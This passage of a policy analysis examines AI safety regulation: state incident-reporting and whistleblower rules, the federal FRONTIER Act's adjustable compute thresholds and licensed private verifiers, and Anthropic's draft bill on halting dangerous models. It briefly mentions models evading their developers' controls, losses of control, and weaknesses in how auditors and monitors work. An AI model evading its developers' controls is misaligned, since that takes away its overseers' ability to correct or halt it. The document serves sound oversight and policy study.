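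Regulators would receive more reports than under the present state laws, but probably a manageable number. Suppose eight developers each reported 250 near misses a year, an official spent half an hour sorting each one, and 40 of the 2,000 needed two weeks of a specialist's time. The work would occupy two to three people. Finding specialists who could understand those 40 reports would be harder than the sorting.

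Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has chosen not to report. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a somewhat wider definition of an incident, which includes the theft of any foundation model's parameters if it damages property. But this definition only helps determine which employees the law covers. The law protects those employees only when they disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law.

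An employee who had told the attorney general about the July intrusion before OpenAI announced it might have had no protection under SB 53. If the intrusion was not reportable, OpenAI did not violate the law by keeping quiet about it, and the employee would have been protected only with reasonable grounds to believe that it revealed a catastrophic danger. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the outside firms that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation, although they may see failures that the company's own staff are reluctant to raise. New York's amended law has no whistleblower section. In Europe, people who work with model providers could report some of the same information through the AI Office's channel.

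Officials keep most of what they receive confidential. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions California's legislators see may have trade secrets removed. The public will get annual summaries without company names. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none filed so far. New York and Illinois will include their summaries in annual reports that also recommend updates to their laws.

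If California's first summary lists no incidents, readers will not know whether developers had a safe year or had problems that did not meet the definition. Under the state's own interpretation, the summary does not have to include the Hugging Face intrusion.

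## The 2026 federal bills: adjustable thresholds and private verifiers

Congress could replace most of these state rules with a single federal law. The main bill before the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but lets a federal official raise it. It would also make the largest developers hire government-licensed private organizations to assess their safety measures.

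Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act. The House referred the bill to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further step as of September. That month Semafor reported that the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was a different one, still being drafted by Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. The FRONTIER Act may therefore never become law in its present form, but it settles many questions that shorter proposals leave open.

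### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers first by compute and then by money. It adds up the revenue and AI spending of a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (a model above 10^26) | any | any | Transparency reports, incident reports |
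| Large frontier developer | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | Also a safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The spending condition resembles the trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, and the bill settles one of the accounting questions their clause left open. A company must count what it pays or owes even if its accountants spread the cost over several years, so $1.2 billion of chips bought for training counts in full. Companies could still argue about how to count chips that train models at night and serve customers during the day.

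If the invented developers in the earlier comparison of revenue and spending triggers kept the same figures for three years, the bill would classify the established laboratory as very large. It would classify the start-up with $40 million in yearly sales, which escapes most duties under the state laws, as large. The company that spends $3 billion a year on many models below 10^26 would remain outside the bill.

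A developer leaves the lowest tier only if it meets both conditions, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion on research and sells nothing would stay there. It would need no safety framework, and if it never released a model, it would have few obligations to the government beyond incident reports. This is a strange result for a bill about catastrophic risk, since such a laboratory gets less scrutiny from customers than its competitors do. Removing the $50 million revenue condition would fix this without burdening small businesses, since none of them spends $1 billion on AI.

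The definition of an affiliate also needs fixing. Read literally, it covers only companies that control each other "through an intermediary," so it leaves out a parent that owns a laboratory directly. A court would probably reject that reading, but a company close to a threshold could use it to delay.

In other respects the bill is stricter than the state laws. The government could fine any frontier developer up to $1 million for each day of a violation, while the states can fine only large developers. Developers would have to report stolen parameters or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours.

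### A threshold that can only go up

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint, could raise the compute threshold and the dollar amounts by regulation after public notice and comment. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for any decision. A change could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication. EPA lacked the power to raise the Clean Air Act's thresholds when carbon dioxide made them unworkable, and the states have not given their agencies this kind of power either.

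However, the official could not lower a threshold or replace compute with another metric. This fits badly with the bill's instruction to choose the level that best covers dangerous models and leaves out harmless ones, taking account of more efficient algorithms. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose that by 2029 a developer could match Mythos's hacking ability with 4 × 10^25 operations. The official could describe the problem in the next review, but only Congress could bring the model under the law.

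It is also unclear whether the official could undo a mistaken increase. The text authorizes regulations that "increase" the thresholds, so a developer could argue that the official has no authority to lower one from 5 × 10^26 back to 10^26. An official worried about this might raise the threshold by less than the caseload justified.

A regulator short of staff should probably raise the revenue and spending thresholds before the compute threshold. The compute threshold defines a frontier model throughout the bill, so raising it to save work would also end incident reports for models below the new line and exempt them from emergency orders. Raising the revenue and spending thresholds would exempt smaller companies from the framework and audit requirements while keeping incident reports and emergency orders in place.

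States could not fill the gaps, because the bill prohibits them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The prohibition protects all AI developers, including those whose models fall below 10^26. If a small model turned out to be dangerous, neither the Commerce Department nor California could extend these duties to its developer.

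The word "new" might preserve obligations that states had already enacted. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reads the bill as displacing the California, New York and Illinois laws. If that is right, there would be a gap between the state and federal requirements, because the prohibition would take effect on enactment and developers would then have a year to publish their federal frameworks.

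The framework that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026 would give the regulator much more discretion by having it later replace the initial compute and cost thresholds with a definition based on capability. The rules could then cover smaller models that have dangerous abilities. But the definition would take far more expertise to write, and companies would have more grounds to challenge it. A simpler amendment to the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise or lower the compute threshold, perhaps with a floor so that start-ups could plan.

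### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill reflected proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Those proposals, summarized in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

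David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the draft covers too many companies. He put its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts today's leading models at about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed figure.

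Sacks is right that the cost of a given amount of computing is falling. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the same training run would cost about $3.5 million in 2026 and less than $2 million in 2028, which many start-ups could afford.

Whether those start-ups would have any obligations depends on the rest of the draft. A condition based on company size could exempt them no matter how many models passed 10^25, and a power to raise the threshold could limit the number of covered models. Neither account of Sacks's objection mentions whether the draft contains such provisions, so the compute figure alone does not establish that the burden would fall on small companies. The EU's experience shows that a power to raise the threshold may not help much if officials are slow to use it.

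Safety advocates complained that the draft would do too little about the companies it covers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

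The Commerce Department would have to prove this in federal court. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

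Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply and answers that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterward, because some mistakes can't be reversed. The three proposals divide the risk of error differently.

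| Proposal | Who can stop a model | Position before a court rules |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | A provisional order can last up to 45 days, with almost no court review until a final order replaces it |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if Commerce asks | The model stays available |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | The government, by emergency order | The order lapses after 72 hours unless officials ask a court to extend it |

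Anthropic has reason to fear arbitrary orders, because it had to withdraw two models in June under a directive the government never published. The FRONTIER Act would also leave a company waiting for weeks if the secretary made a mistake, although the company would be entitled to a hearing if it asked for one. But Anthropic's procedure would demand a lot of an agency with few specialists. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Since the court would not defer to the evaluator, Commerce would then need its own experts to make the case against a company that knew the model far better.

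The draft also seems hard to update. Hashim writes that it would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. He does consider its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic promised changes after the criticism, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino wrote that the next version would make it clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

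### What private verifiers would do

Illinois will try private verification before the federal government does, unless a federal law overrides the state's. From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual audit. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly audit of whether a large developer followed its own framework. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough, which is much harder than checking whether they followed it.

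| | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the evaluator | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Government approval | None | License from Commerce | Registration with Commerce |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months | Periodic |
| What the government receives | A redacted report | The full report, at the same time as the developer | Notice of any imminent risk within 72 hours |

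Developers could pay their evaluators under all three arrangements. The compliance audit and Anthropic's draft both prohibit payments that depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act leaves the details for licensed verifiers to Commerce, which would have to write conflict-of-interest rules and require verifiers to disclose their funding sources.

Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would see far more than the public does. A developer would have to give them access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but it could make compliance auditors read material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. A licensed verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, so Commerce would know what the verifier had not seen. Access to unpublished information proved useful in METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, where examples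 withheld from the public lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

The government's own access is less consistent. Commerce would receive each licensed assessment in full and could ask for the supporting material. One provision entitles it only to a redacted report of the compliance audit, while another requires developers to send unredacted copies of whatever they publish with redactions. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue over violations.

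The schedule deals fairly well with audits that go out of date. After each assessment, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. If the verifier concludes that a new capability has invalidated an earlier finding, it must report this within seven days. Commerce can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

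### Expertise, money and supervision

The main advantage is that Commerce would not need to hire a team for every large developer. Private organizations can pay higher salaries than the civil service and don't have to wait for Congress to appropriate money. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which supports independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science develops.

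Competition among verifiers can also lower audit quality, because a developer that chooses its own verifier may look for a lenient one. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects the unlicensed evaluators in Anthropic's draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price, Hashim reports.

Licensing reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce revoke a license if a verifier ignored its own approved methods, lost its independence or approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected. The last ground is a weak check because catastrophes are rare. A careless verifier could approve models for ten years without a disaster, and its record would look the same as a careful verifier's. Commerce would learn more by repeating some of the tests itself or ordering a second verifier to do so, both of which the bill allows.

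The standard the verifiers apply is also loose. Fathom credits the bill with setting "one public standard," but that standard requires verifiers to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree about that even if they agreed on every test result. Unless Commerce's rules limited how far those judgments could differ, developers could hire the verifier with the most generous view of the benefits.

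Lawsuits would do little to discipline verifiers. Licensed verifiers would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless victims proved by clear and convincing evidence that willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The argument for immunity is that few organizations would accept the work if one mistake could lead to billions of dollars in claims. But immunity would leave Commerce with nearly all the responsibility for catching bad verifiers.

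The bill includes a delay in case there are too few verifiers. Very large developers would not have to hire one until a year after Commerce licenses the first organization with capacity to take on the work. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so if the first license took another six months, assessments might not begin until two years after enactment. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers existed and how independent they were.

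As a hypothetical example, if seven developers qualified as very large and verifying each one took ten specialists working all year, verifiers would have to employ 70 people, more than half the number of technical staff at the British AI Security Institute. They would recruit from the same small pool as the institute, CAISI and the developers. Many of the best candidates would have worked for a developer or hope to in the future, so strict independence rules would make the pool even smaller.

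A small market also makes licenses hard to revoke. If only two organizations held them, revoking one could leave several developers without an assessor, and Commerce might tolerate poor work to avoid this.

Commerce would therefore still need experts, though fewer of them, because it would review a handful of verifiers instead of every new model. Before issuing a license, it would have to find every element of the applicant's plan adequate, which takes much the same knowledge as judging a developer's safety framework. In the invented example, Commerce would also receive at least 14 assessment reports a year, and someone would have to recognize a weak one. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that CAISI would have licensed the verifiers under the June discussion draft, and that industry complained about an "aggressive auditing regime."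 The July bill gives the job to the Under Secretary, who would presumably still want CAISI's testers to help.

Brundage and colleagues wanted a separate body to audit the auditors. The FRONTIER Act gives that role to the government, which avoids another layer of private organizations with the same conflicts of interest but leaves the Commerce Department with more work.

### Finding the companies that need an auditor

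None of this helps the government identify which companies should have hired an auditor. A developer calculates its own compute, revenue and spending, and hires a verifier only after deciding that it is covered. If a company counted 9 × 10^25 operations when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^26, it would not hire an auditor under either the Illinois law or the federal bill, so no auditor would find the mistake.

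The FRONTIER Act offers few other ways to find a developer that hasn't registered. A large one could owe $10,000 a day for failing to register, and the public list would make a well-known company's absence obvious. But the bill does not expressly let Commerce demand training records from an unregistered company. It also lacks SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers and its requirement that data centers identify large customers and keep records on them.

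Verifiers can help a little. One with access to a very large developer's records might notice that the company had left a second above-threshold model out of its framework. But if it found a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, the commerce secretary could not suspend that model under the bill's emergency power, which covers only frontier models and, in some cases, models derived from a frontier model already under an order.

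Checking whether a rule covers a company takes skills that are easier to find than those needed to judge safety. An accountant can confirm how much a company spent on AI, and an engineer with the data center's logs can confirm how many operations a training run used. Neither needs to know about pathogens or software exploits. Congress could require every company that spends $1 billion on AI over 36 months to submit a certified count of the operations in its largest training run, even if the count is below 10^26. Commerce would then have a short list of companies near the threshold, and it could compare their counts with their chip purchases before deciding where to send its few specialists.
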